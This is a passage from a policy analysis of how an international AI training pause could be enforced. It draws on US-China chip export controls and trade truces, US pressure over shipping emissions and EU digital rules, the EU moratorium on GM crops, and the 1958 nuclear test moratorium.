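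The dispute grew much larger in April 2025, when Trump announced tariffs on almost every trading partner. China responded with its own tariffs and put seven rare-earth elements under export control, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Rare earths are used to make magnets for cars, weapons and electronics. Some of the tariffs reached 145% before the two sides backed down.

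A second round began on 29 September 2025, when the United States extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Ten days later China announced much broader rare-earth controls. Trump then threatened a 100% tariff from 1 November, according to Reporter.gr's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία με ερωτηματικά*.

Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended the new rare-earth controls and the United States suspended the subsidiaries rule, both for a year, according to Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι*. The United States also cut one set of tariffs from 20% to 10%, leaving the total tariff on Chinese goods at about 47%. In November China suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. But it kept its general licensing requirements, so it could still hold back minerals by delaying approvals.

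Tobin Marcus, an analyst quoted in Macao News' *Xi-Trump summit yields results in South Korea*, thinks China used rare earths and a boycott of American soybeans to force the tariff cut. If he is right, the retaliation succeeded against tariffs and probably against an export control that was only a month old. It did not get China access to Nvidia's best chips, an issue Xi and Trump left unresolved.

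### Strains in the truce

According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), the truce also rested on a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions as long as China kept supplying critical minerals. In January 2026 the United States even relaxed one restriction. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it began reviewing licence applications for certain chips going to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

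In September Bessent announced that the truce, due to expire on 10 November 2026, would continue until 10 January 2027. He said China was buying the soybeans it had promised but not enough of other farm products, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). American officials also complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly, while China complained about new American trade restrictions. A tacit understanding has no written terms, so each side could believe that the other had broken it first.

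### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, BIS released a rule on remote access to advanced chips. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The fullest description is in National Law Review (2026).

The rule creates an end-use control, meaning that the need for a licence depends on how the buyer will use the goods. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The same limit applies to companies based in Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries, and to foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is based in any of these places.

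TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit therefore equals about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives 750. The figure of 330 in VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* is for Nvidia's more advanced chips, which have a higher TPP.

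The table shows how long 760 H100s would take to complete training runs of different sizes if each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

| Training run | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (the ban in the MIRI draft) | 38 days |
| 3 × 10²⁴ operations (DeepSeek-V3) | 114 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | About 10 years |

Without a licence, a Chinese company could therefore rent enough compute to train another DeepSeek-V3 in about four months, but not enough to compete at the frontier. This suits a government that wants to stay ahead, but a coalition enforcing the MIRI limit would need a much lower threshold.

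A company might try to stay below 12 million by renting from several data centres, but the rule counts data centres together if they share computing resources or workloads. Renting this way should therefore work only for separate projects or if the company can hide the connection. Suppliers are expected to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, and to treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign.

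The rule can affect chips that are already installed, unlike a ban on sales. A foreign data centre needs American permission if it starts providing restricted access after receiving its chips. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date of 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that do not comply could lose access to future exports. That threat is serious for a company that wants to keep expanding, but weaker for one that already has all the chips it needs.

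The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments every month. The Commerce Department could also impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia had already announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

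Foreign factories now have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip designed by a Chinese company is not meant for a data centre, which makes the hardware for powerful AI models harder to obtain. BIS also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that it had never enforced, and with it a control on exporting the weights of trained AI models.

Domestic politics probably had a lot to do with the timing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to that controversy. Congress had also been pressing for stricter controls, and the House had passed a bill on remote access in January. If a scandal can upset an understanding between two presidents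 within days, neither government can be very sure what the other will do.

### The effects on Chinese developers

Tencent has given the clearest sign of a slowdown. Its president, Martin Lau, told analysts that it would train its Hunyuan models more slowly and delay updates, according to the Hindustan Times. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. The same article reports no delays at Z.ai or Moonshot, two smaller developers, but describes their prospects as much worse. Both are unprofitable and have to keep releasing new models to raise money, whereas Tencent and Alibaba have other income and are believed to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips.

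These are early signs, because the 90-day period had not ended by early December. On the day after the announcement, shares in Z.ai fell by as much as 6.8%, while shares in SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 9%. Investors apparently expected the rule to hurt model developers and help the domestic chip industry.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access to rented foreign data centres provided nearly a quarter of China's AI compute, and smuggled chips another fifth. Before the new rule, the institute expected remote access to provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling 7%. Remote access was becoming the main way around the controls, which helps explain why Washington acted against it.

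Companies that only use AI in their products have noticed little effect from the chip controls. Jia Zijian, the founder of an education technology company, told AFP that few of them train their own models and that any that do can manage with less powerful chips. A restriction on training compute can therefore slow the development of frontier models without depriving most businesses of AI, which might make a pause on training easier for governments to accept.

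Chinese developers are turning to domestic chips. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, and Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on its own chips. Huawei supplied a fifth of China's AI processors in 2025, about twice its share two years earlier. The bank UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025.

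A larger domestic share does not necessarily mean more chips. Suppose China gets 40 chips from domestic factories and 60 from abroad. If foreign supply falls to 5, the domestic share rises from 40% to 89%, even though the factories make no more chips. UBS presumably expects output to grow as well, but there are serious obstacles. SMIC cannot make the most advanced chips, partly because it struggles to buy the best equipment. CXMT, another Chinese company, has just started making its latest generation of high-bandwidth memory, and only a fifth of that output is usable.

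The Chinese government has made the short-term shortage worse by effectively blocking imports of the H200, which the United States allows Nvidia to sell. It wants companies to use domestic alternatives, so the low orders that Bessent described partly reflect this policy. Beijing seems willing to accept slower AI development now to become less vulnerable to American pressure later.

### China's response up to early December

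China's response to the remote-access rule was much milder than its response to the measures of 2025.

| Date in 2026 | Chinese action |
|---|---|
| 17 November | The foreign and commerce ministries condemn the rule, and the commerce ministry threatens countermeasures |
| 18–19 November | Xi greets Trump at the airport in Shenzhen and holds talks with him |
| 24 November | China extends the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January 2027 |
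| 26 November | The commerce ministry reserves the right to respond to a new American tariff plan |
| 30 November | China announces export controls on advanced robots, starting on 29 December |
| 1 December | The commerce ministry criticises the rule again |

On 17 November China threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", but its commerce ministry also asked for consultations, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days later Xi told Trump that they should manage disagreements to keep conflicts from escalating. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that the Chinese account of their talks did not mention chips.

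The robot controls may not have been a response to the chip rule. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) attributes them to the robots' military uses. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) calls them a tit-for-tat move after American restrictions on foreign robots in July. The controls require licences for legged robots and some wheeled ones that meet certain standards of weight, speed or climbing ability, and for related parts and technology. Most finished two-legged robots appear to be exempt, according to AP's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots*. Whatever the motive, the controls give China another product that it could withhold later, while doing little immediate harm to the United States.

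On 25 November the United States proposed a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, on top of the 25% duties from Trump's first term. The proposal was within the limits of the truce, but the tariff could rise to 40% if trade talks collapsed, according to Business Standard's *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat*. On 30 November three US government bodies warned companies about the risks of doing business in China. China's commerce ministry rejected the warning the next day and accused Washington of trying to suppress Chinese AI, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*.

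In early December the truce was still in force and due to expire on 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December. *美中 무역휴전 '아슬아슬'...다음달 정상회담이 고비될 듯* (정, 2026) reports that China could restore its rare-earth controls and a suspended 24% tariff on American goods if the truce lapses, and that the two negotiating teams were in close contact about an extension.

### How quickly denial works

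Chinese developers had for some time been only about six months behind American ones before the latest rule, according to the Hindustan Times. Four years of chip controls had not stopped them from training advanced models. The controls may have kept them from catching up completely, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls. Export controls may delay AI development in a large country with good engineers, but a coalition could not rely on them to stop it.

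Rented compute is much easier to cut off than chips a country already owns. A chip in Shanghai keeps working after a ban, but the operator of a data centre in Malaysia can end a customer's access immediately. The 90-day deadline could therefore have a greater effect in one quarter than a ban on new sales. A coalition that wanted leverage over possible holdouts would do better to rent them compute than to sell them chips, and the MIRI draft would allow this. Holdouts would see the danger, though, and some would pay more to own their chips.

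Even losing all its rented compute might set China back by only a few months. If China's compute supply would otherwise double every year, a rate assumed here for illustration, losing a quarter of it would delay its growth by about five months, and losing 45% by about ten. The delay at the frontier could be longer, because Chinese companies rented foreign chips especially for training, or shorter, because DeepSeek has trained powerful models with a fraction of the compute its American competitors use.

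A five-month delay would not matter much to a pause meant to last decades. It would be more useful to the United States during a short unilateral pause, because it could nearly double a six-month lead. But chip controls have already produced some of the available delay, so a president who announced a pause could gain only from restrictions not yet imposed.

### How the controls leak

Each time Washington closed one route, Chinese companies used another, turning from direct purchases to foreign affiliates and then to rented data centres, while smugglers brought chips into China. An analyst quoted in the Hindustan Times expects middlemen to look for compute in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The end-use control applies there too, so middlemen seeking compute above the limit would have to hide who the customer was. Some demand will probably return to smuggling. On 30 November Nvidia announced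 that it had deployed technology to track the location of its chips, which should make smuggling harder.

Chinese developers can also make up for missing chips through distillation, which means asking a more capable model many questions and training their own model on its answers. American AI companies have tried to prevent this. Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor, said these efforts and the chip controls together amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term. During a pause, the leading models would stop improving, so distillation could help a holdout catch up with them but would be less useful for surpassing them.

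Third countries such as Malaysia and Singapore host data centres that earn money from foreign customers, and they have no particular reason to care whether the United States stays ahead of China. They might be more willing to enforce a pause that they believed protected everyone. But a pause could also make smuggling more profitable. If American and allied companies stopped large training runs, they might have chips to spare, and a holdout would be willing to pay more for them than anyone at home.

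China's mineral ban was evaded in a similar way, but a country can also reduce its exports without a ban. It can approve licences slowly and say it is following normal procedures, which makes deliberate pressure hard to prove. American complaints about magnets may reflect deliberate delays of this kind, though slow deliveries could also have ordinary bureaucratic causes.

### Why both sides stopped short

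China could have responded powerfully in November 2026 by imposing new restrictions on rare earths, but it did not. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, attributes this restraint to divisions in Washington. She thinks officials in Beijing regard Trump as their best hope of preventing further controls, and that new rare earth restrictions would destroy the truce. Trump gave them some reason for hope on 23 November, when he helped Huang, who opposes strict chip controls, return to his post. Hours later, China extended its suspension of mineral export controls.

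Xi also has domestic reasons to avoid a crisis. Dan Wang of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, says Xi wants stable relations before the Communist Party congress in October 2027 (The Standard, *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs*, 2026).

The American government had also been cautious. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. In 2025, shortages of rare earths disrupted American car and defence companies. Another trade war would also raise prices, already the main complaint of voters who had just given Democrats control of Congress, as The Standard noted in *Trump's new tariffs aim to prise global trade from China's grip*.

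Both governments also benefit from keeping their strongest economic measures in reserve. China can threaten to cut off rare earths as long as American companies depend on its supplies, but actually cutting them off would give those companies a reason to build mines and refineries elsewhere. American chip controls similarly give China a reason to develop its own chips. Short extensions of the truce let each side keep its threat without pushing the other to find alternatives, but they leave businesses unsure whether they will have supplies in three months.

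China might abandon this restraint in response to an attempt to enforce a pause. The remote-access rule leaves China free to develop AI with the chips it has, whereas a demand to stop would give it a stronger reason to use the measures it had held back, including restrictions on rare earths. However, its response could be milder if the United States had already stopped its own development and proposed the same terms for both countries, because China could no longer complain that the rule existed to keep it behind. The dispute provides no evidence on which effect would be stronger.

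### Whether chip controls make a joint pause harder to negotiate

The trade throttling proposal described earlier works only if China believes Washington would lift its export controls in return for a slowdown. The November rule makes this harder to believe, because China's commerce ministry says the rule violates an understanding between the two leaders. According to CNA, Trump has suggested letting Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China in a few years, when newer products have overtaken them. That would preserve the American lead but not reward China for slowing down.

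If UBS is right about 2028, access to American chips will also be a much less attractive offer by then. Companies that have rebuilt their software for Huawei chips may not want to switch back, and Beijing has already shown with the H200 that it will refuse American chips to support its own industry.

Inspection could also become harder. Nvidia can track its own chips, and BIS will receive monthly reports listing the quantity, computing power and end users of some exports. This is much of the information inspectors would need during a pause. But neither source covers chips that Huawei designs and SMIC manufactures, so inspectors would depend more on Chinese records and access to Chinese factories.

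Supporters of the controls can reply that the United States would have nothing to trade if it had sold China all the chips it wanted. At Busan, the United States suspended an export control in exchange for China suspending one of its own. Keeping China behind may also make an American president more willing to pause, because the United States would be in less danger of losing its lead. These are good reasons to think that the controls could help a negotiation in the next year or two, if Washington were willing to give them up.

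So far it has not offered to, and using the controls for advantage has probably made a joint pause harder to reach. The damage seems limited, since Trump and Xi still promised more cooperation on AI three days after the new rule. But a pause would require China to accept American assurances about technology that the United States has spent four years trying to keep from it.

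## Trade pressure on governments that restrict an industry

China can respond to American trade pressure by withholding minerals, but most governments that might adopt an AI pause have nothing comparable to withhold. The Netherlands and Taiwan have companies, ASML and TSMC, that could cut off the supply of advanced chips, but both governments depend on American protection. The United States has often threatened such governments with trade penalties for restricting an industry. It got most of what it wanted over shipping emissions, less over European digital rules, and very little over genetically modified crops.

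### The shipping-emissions framework

In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, approved the Net-Zero Framework, which would have required ships to cut their greenhouse gas emissions per unit of fuel energy from 2028. Ships that missed the targets would have had to buy "remedial units", and the money would have helped developing countries clean up their shipping, according to Carbon Brief's *UPDATED* (2026). Few shipowners would switch to cleaner fuel without a compulsory charge, because it is much more expensive. Ordinary fuel oil cost about $484 a tonne in Singapore in September 2025, while the equivalent amount of sustainable methanol cost $1,897, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025).

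The United States began with a vague warning. On 9 April 2025 it left the International Maritime Organization (IMO) talks, urged other governments to reconsider and said it might take "reciprocal measures", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025). E&E News' *Trump tries to sink shipping talks with new climate attack* describes these measures as a way to offset any fees on American ships. The IMO's environment committee still approved the framework by 63 votes to 16 before its session ended on 11 April, so the warning had little visible effect.

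But the committee still had to adopt the framework formally in October, which gave Washington six months to change votes. On 12 August four cabinet secretaries opposed it in a *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025). Within a week the State Department said it was preparing tariffs, visa restrictions and port levies, as Schonhardt (2025) reported in *Trump threatens to use tariffs to derail global climate measure*. In a document quoted in e-mc2.gr's *Trump threatens vulnerable countries before key shipping emissions vote*, the United States threatened to impose the port levies on any ship owned, operated or registered in a country that supported the framework, and to review visas for that country's sailors.

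On 10 October, a week before the vote, three of the secretaries also threatened sanctions on officials who sponsored such policies, competition investigations and a ban on ships entering American ports. Nine diplomats told the New York Times that American officials had made threats in private too (Friedman, Bearak and Smialek, *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*). They said the officials had threatened to stop Filipino sailors from going ashore in American ports, and had told a Jamaican negotiator that he would never be able to visit the United States again. Eight European sources gave E&E News a similar account, which included threats to the visas of negotiators' relatives (*US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules*).

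The US government denies making personal threats, and the witnesses are anonymous, but the government does not dispute that the campaign took place. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said publicly that he had spoken to officials in about 20 countries and enlisted two other cabinet secretaries to make calls.

On 17 October Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning the discussion for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, and would have failed if four supporters had voted against it. IMO (2025) describes the result only as an agreement to adjourn while members worked towards consensus. The adjournment also delayed unrelated rules, including a new zone to reduce air pollution from ships in the North Atlantic, according to Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* (2025).

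### How much the threats changed

*Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed* (India Shipping News, 2025) reports that researchers at University College London think the changes of position since April are evidence that the American threats worked. They are probably right about small countries that depend on American trade and visas, but the threats explain less about China and India, which had supported the framework in April and also voted to adjourn. China was then in a trade war with the United States and was resisting much heavier threats. Some governments already had doubts about the framework, and a State Department official told Friedman and colleagues that American and Saudi opposition had made it easier for those governments to vote against it. A vote for delay was also easier to defend at home than a vote against cutting emissions.

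The threats did not work on everyone. Several Pacific island states had abstained in April because they thought the framework was too weak, but they supported it in October. Rising seas endanger their territory, so they had more to lose if the framework failed than if they faced a port levy.

After winning the delay, the United States asked for more. A draft cable of February 2026 told other governments to stop considering the framework. An accompanying paper ruled out any financial penalty, carbon tax or multilateral fund, and called for an end to the EU's own carbon charges on shipping (Schonhardt, *Trump delayed a global carbon tax*, 2026). On 16 March, the United States formally asked the IMO to drop the framework (National Law Review, *IMO Net-Zero Framework*, 2026).

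Support partly recovered by the next session, which ended on 1 May. UCL counted 59 countries in favour of using the framework as the basis for further work, according to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*. Five of them had switched back and ten had previously abstained. Another 51 countries wanted to reopen the framework.

| Date | For the framework | For delay or major changes | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
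| April 2025 (vote to approve) | 63 | 16 | 80% |
| October 2025 (vote to adjourn) | 49 | 57 | 46% |
| May 2026 (positions in debate) | 59 | 51 | 54% |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because the questions differed and nobody forced a vote in May. But they show why the recovery was not enough. Under the treaty that the framework would amend, adoption without consensus takes two-thirds of the parties that vote, so opponents can block it with slightly more than a third. *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the State Department also claimed the May session as a success because the IMO agreed to keep considering alternatives without a carbon price.

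The IMO had reserved 4 December 2026 for a possible adoption session but used the day for its regular meeting. A coalition of 107 shipping organisations had asked that week for a compromise because it feared differing national rules (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Carbon-Pricing Deal Appears Headed for Another Delay*). The talks ended without a carbon price, which cannot now begin before 2029 (The Straits Times, *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal*). Governments will choose next year between a fee on shipping emissions and an alternative (WSOC-TV, *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*).

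They will start from a weaker text. Carbon Brief reports that the new text replaces the two tiers of targets with a single one for an unspecified period. It also lets shipping companies invest in their own clean projects instead of paying into the fund, an idea that came from a group including Saudi Arabia and Iraq. A company could then earn a return on the money it owed for missing its target.

The American campaign took about two months to work once the threats became specific. The framework survives, but a one-year delay has become at least two, and the final version will probably be weaker. Washington threatened penalties only against countries that supported the framework, and enough of them backed down before it had to impose any.

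### What this means for a pause agreed through the UN

A pause that needed the votes of most countries would be vulnerable to American tariff threats. Many governments have no AI industry to pause and might see little benefit in a halt, so they would have little reason to risk tariffs for it. An agreement among the few states that control chip production would not need those governments' votes, but each member would matter so much that Washington could concentrate its threats on it. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, for example, it could not share the blame with 60 other governments.

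A long gap between approval and adoption would also be dangerous. Under the MIRI draft, members would restrict chip sales from the start, which would give them some leverage. Supporters of the shipping framework had only the promise of future rules. They could have offered to compensate each other for American penalties, but did not organise anything on that scale before the vote.

Governments might be more willing to resist trade pressure if they believed that superintelligence might kill everyone, because a tariff would seem small by comparison, as it did to some of the Pacific islands. But the United States would also have more at stake. A shipping charge would have raised import prices a little, while cutting off lithography machines could stop the growth of the industry that Washington considers most important to its power.

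If the United States itself wanted a pause, it could use the same methods to win votes for one. They would work best on countries that were never likely to build frontier AI, and worst on China.

### Digital taxes and European fines

Trump has also used trade threats against taxes and rules that fall mainly on American technology companies. He got the quickest result from Canada, which had introduced a 3% tax on large companies' revenue from digital services. On 27 June 2025 he broke off trade talks with Canada and promised new tariffs. Two days later, just before the first payments were due, Canada announced that it would repeal the tax. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, so a general tariff would have cost it far more than the tax could raise.

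American pressure had less effect on France. France introduced its own 3% digital services tax in 2019, and an American investigation found that the tax discriminated against American companies. The first Trump administration announced 25% tariffs on $1.3 billion of French goods but suspended them before they took effect. France delayed collection of the tax for most of 2020 and then resumed it.

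The EU has given up some plans while keeping its existing laws. The European Commission considered a digital levy but left it out of its July 2025 budget proposals. In its trade agreement with Trump that summer, it confirmed that it would not make online platforms pay telephone companies for using their networks. But it refused to bargain over the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms can favour their own services, or over its law on illegal online content. Four days after the two sides published the agreement, Trump threatened to impose higher tariffs and restrict chip exports to countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies.

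The largest recent test came on 23 July 2026, when the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Of this, €460 million was for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million was for restrictions in its app store, according to The News International's *Trump orders EU trade probe over $1B Google fine* (2026). The next day, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, and announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices. He also predicted that the penalties would be "entirely reversed".

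Trump could not impose a tariff immediately. A new investigation would take months, although he could revive the old investigation into digital taxes, according to Mason in *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine*. He could have acted much faster before February, when the Supreme Court ruled against using the emergency powers law to impose tariffs. The 2025 agreement also capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15%, so a large new tariff would risk the concessions he had won. The delay gives the targeted government time to negotiate, but it also leaves businesses under threat for longer.

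### Whether the Commission softened its enforcement

The Google fine was small. An EU official put it at 0.22% of the company's annual revenue, according to The AZB's *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google antitrust fine sparks fresh trade row*. The law allows up to 10% for a first offence, about 45 times as much, and up to 20% for a company that keeps breaking the rules. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, so the small fine does not prove that Trump frightened the Commission.

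The evidence that trade pressure affected the timing of fines is better. In September 2025 the Commission postponed a separate fine on Google, for abusing its position in online advertising, after the EU's trade commissioner raised concerns. It imposed the fine a few days later. That fine was €2.95 billion, more than three times as large as the one in July 2026, and Trump threatened a Section 301 investigation in 2025 too.

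Trump also targeted individuals, as in the shipping campaign. In December 2025, after the Commission had fined the social network X, the State Department barred the former commissioner Thierry Breton and four other Europeans from the United States over what it called censorship. The Commission still fined Google seven months later and defended that fine after Trump's threat. So far, American pressure seems to have made the Commission more careful about starting new projects and acting at politically awkward times, but has not stopped it from enforcing existing laws.

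The EU can resist American trade pressure better than Canada because it sends only about a fifth of its exports to the United States and can retaliate as a single market. In 2023 it adopted an anti-coercion law that lets it restrict a foreign country's trade, investment and access to public contracts in response to economic threats. It chose not to use that law in 2025, partly because it needed American military support for Ukraine. Dependence on that military support might matter more than any tariff to a European country that pauses AI.

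The pressure the EU would face over an AI pause depends on what the pause banned. If it banned only large training runs in the EU, American companies would lose little, because they do most of their frontier training elsewhere. Some might be glad to have fewer European competitors. If it also banned the sale of foreign models trained in runs above the size limit, it would close one of American companies' largest markets to those models. Google publicly welcomed Trump's intervention over its EU fine, and a sales ban would give American AI companies a much stronger reason to ask for help.

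Restricting chip exports, as Trump threatened to do, could not make a pausing country resume training. But the country would probably still want chips to run existing models, so the restrictions could hurt its hospitals, banks and armed forces.

### The AI Act's delays

The EU has also postponed part of its AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI according to how dangerous its use is. The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, were due to apply in August 2026. They will now apply in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The delay came while Washington was complaining about European rules, but the timing alone doesn't show that American pressure caused it.

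Most of the evidence points to causes inside Europe for the European Commission's proposal to postpone its high-risk AI rules. The technical standards that companies needed for compliance were late, and many member states had not appointed their regulators on time. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. The Commission rejected the idea within days. But Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister whose report on European competitiveness had been influential, called for a pause on the high-risk rules in September, and France and Germany asked for a one-year delay in November. The Commission proposed the postponement the day after the French and German request, but it had been preparing the proposal for months, so that request was not the only cause.

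American officials were pressing for changes over the same period. In April 2025 they objected to the EU's planned code of practice for general-purpose models, such as those made by OpenAI and Google. The Financial Times reported in November that the Commission had been discussing adjustments to the act with the Trump administration. A few days after the Commission published its proposal, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, offered lower steel tariffs if the EU changed its digital rules. The earlier discussions may have influenced the proposal, but Lutnick's offer came too late to do so.

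Domestic lobbying and poor preparation explain the European Commission's delay of parts of the AI Act better than American pressure does, though that pressure probably made the delay easier to propose. If the Commission had mainly been trying to satisfy the United States, it would have had most reason to postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which fall largely on American developers. Those duties began on schedule in August 2025, and the Commission instead postponed rules that also burden thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers.

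Domestic and foreign pressure overlap somewhat, because American companies also lobby in Brussels and work with European business groups. Even so, a government planning a pause is likely to meet its first serious opposition at home. European manufacturers wanted more time to comply with rules on how they used AI. They might care less about a cap on training if existing models remained available, but the cap would matter a great deal to Mistral, which trains its own models.

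### The moratorium on genetically modified crops

The EU once maintained something similar to an AI pause despite American opposition. In October 1998 it stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops, although no law required it to. Approvals needed the support of enough member governments, and in June 1999 five of them, led by France, said they would block new ones until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Crops already approved stayed on the market. Many supporters of an AI pause describe a similar aim, which is to halt new products until safety rules exist.

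The United States complained for several years before taking legal action. American farm groups estimated that they were losing about $300 million a year in maize sales. In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina brought a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO). After the required consultations, the WTO set up a panel in August to judge the dispute. The complainants could not lawfully retaliate with tariffs until they won.

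The EU resumed approvals in May 2004, when the Commission allowed imports of an insect-resistant sweetcorn. This was a year after the complaint but more than two years before the ruling. The simplest explanation for the timing is that the EU had just introduced the labelling and tracing rules that the five governments had demanded. The complaint may have helped the Commission, which wanted to end the moratorium, to overrule reluctant governments.

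The panel reported in September 2006 that the EU had maintained a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused "undue delay" in its approval procedures, including for 24 of the 27 applications in dispute. It also found that bans on particular crops in six member states were not based on proper risk assessments. But it did not decide whether GM foods were safe, and it neither denied the EU's right to require approval before sale nor required the EU to accept GM crops.

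Little changed on European farms. In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate, then agreed to suspend the request. Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, both in return for regular talks. In 2015 the EU gave its members more freedom to ban GM crops from their own fields, and 17 of the 28 did so across their whole territory. European farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, and almost all of it is in Spain and Portugal. But the EU has approved imports of dozens of GM crops for food or animal feed, and its livestock eat large amounts of GM soya from the Americas.

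### Why a pause might be harder to defend

WTO law would be a weaker threat to an AI pause than it was to restrictions on GM crops. The GM ruling rested on an agreement about food safety and animal and plant health, which requires governments to assess risks and complete approval procedures without undue delay. No similar agreement covers the training of AI models, and a country that stops its own companies from training them is not blocking imports. A ban on foreign AI services could break a country's trade commitments, but a case would probably take years. The losing side could then appeal to a WTO court that has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States has blocked new appointments. Washington would be more likely to threaten tariffs directly, as it did over shipping.

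The EU also gave up little by resisting GM crops. Its farmers missed some gains in yield and convenience, but most voters disliked the technology and shops could sell other food. A country that paused AI while others kept developing it might fall further behind in productivity and military strength each year. Domestic support for the pause could therefore weaken even if foreign pressure stayed the same.

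A pausing government could reduce both problems by copying the division between farming and imports. It would ban large training runs at home but let its companies buy access to foreign models. Exporters would have little reason to complain, and the country would keep many of the benefits of AI. But its companies would be paying foreign developers to continue the work the government had stopped for safety reasons.

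## How rival states responded to earlier moratoria

The dispute over GM crops set allies against each other. Military rivals have also paused dangerous work, most importantly nuclear testing and biological weapons development. A majority of countries voted to halt commercial whaling against the wishes of a few others.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and people around the world came to fear the radioactive fallout. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes the great political pressure on Washington when Moscow announced on 31 March 1958 that it was stopping its tests. Moscow gave up little at first, because it had just finished a large series of tests and the Americans were about to start theirs.

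*Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023), a study of nuclear cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, finds that the US government was divided over whether to agree to a halt in nuclear testing. President Eisenhower's science adviser thought a halt would protect the US lead in warhead design, while the Defense Department thought it would hurt the United States unless inspectors could verify it. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles worried more about the country's reputation, because foreign critics blamed it for continuing to test.

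Eisenhower first added tests to the planned series so that his laboratories would have more data during a halt. In August he offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the other two countries did the same. All three tested again before that date. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October. It carried out two more in the first days of November, but Eisenhower chose to overlook them. By then, seven months had passed since the Soviet announcement. A government that announced an AI pause months in advance would probably set off a similar rush to finish training runs.

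### What inspectors could have seen

Scientists from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Then data from the last American tests suggested that the underground limit was nearer 20 kilotons. Burr and Montford say this correction turned out to be wrong, but it convinced American officials that they needed many more posts and visits to the sites of suspicious tremors.

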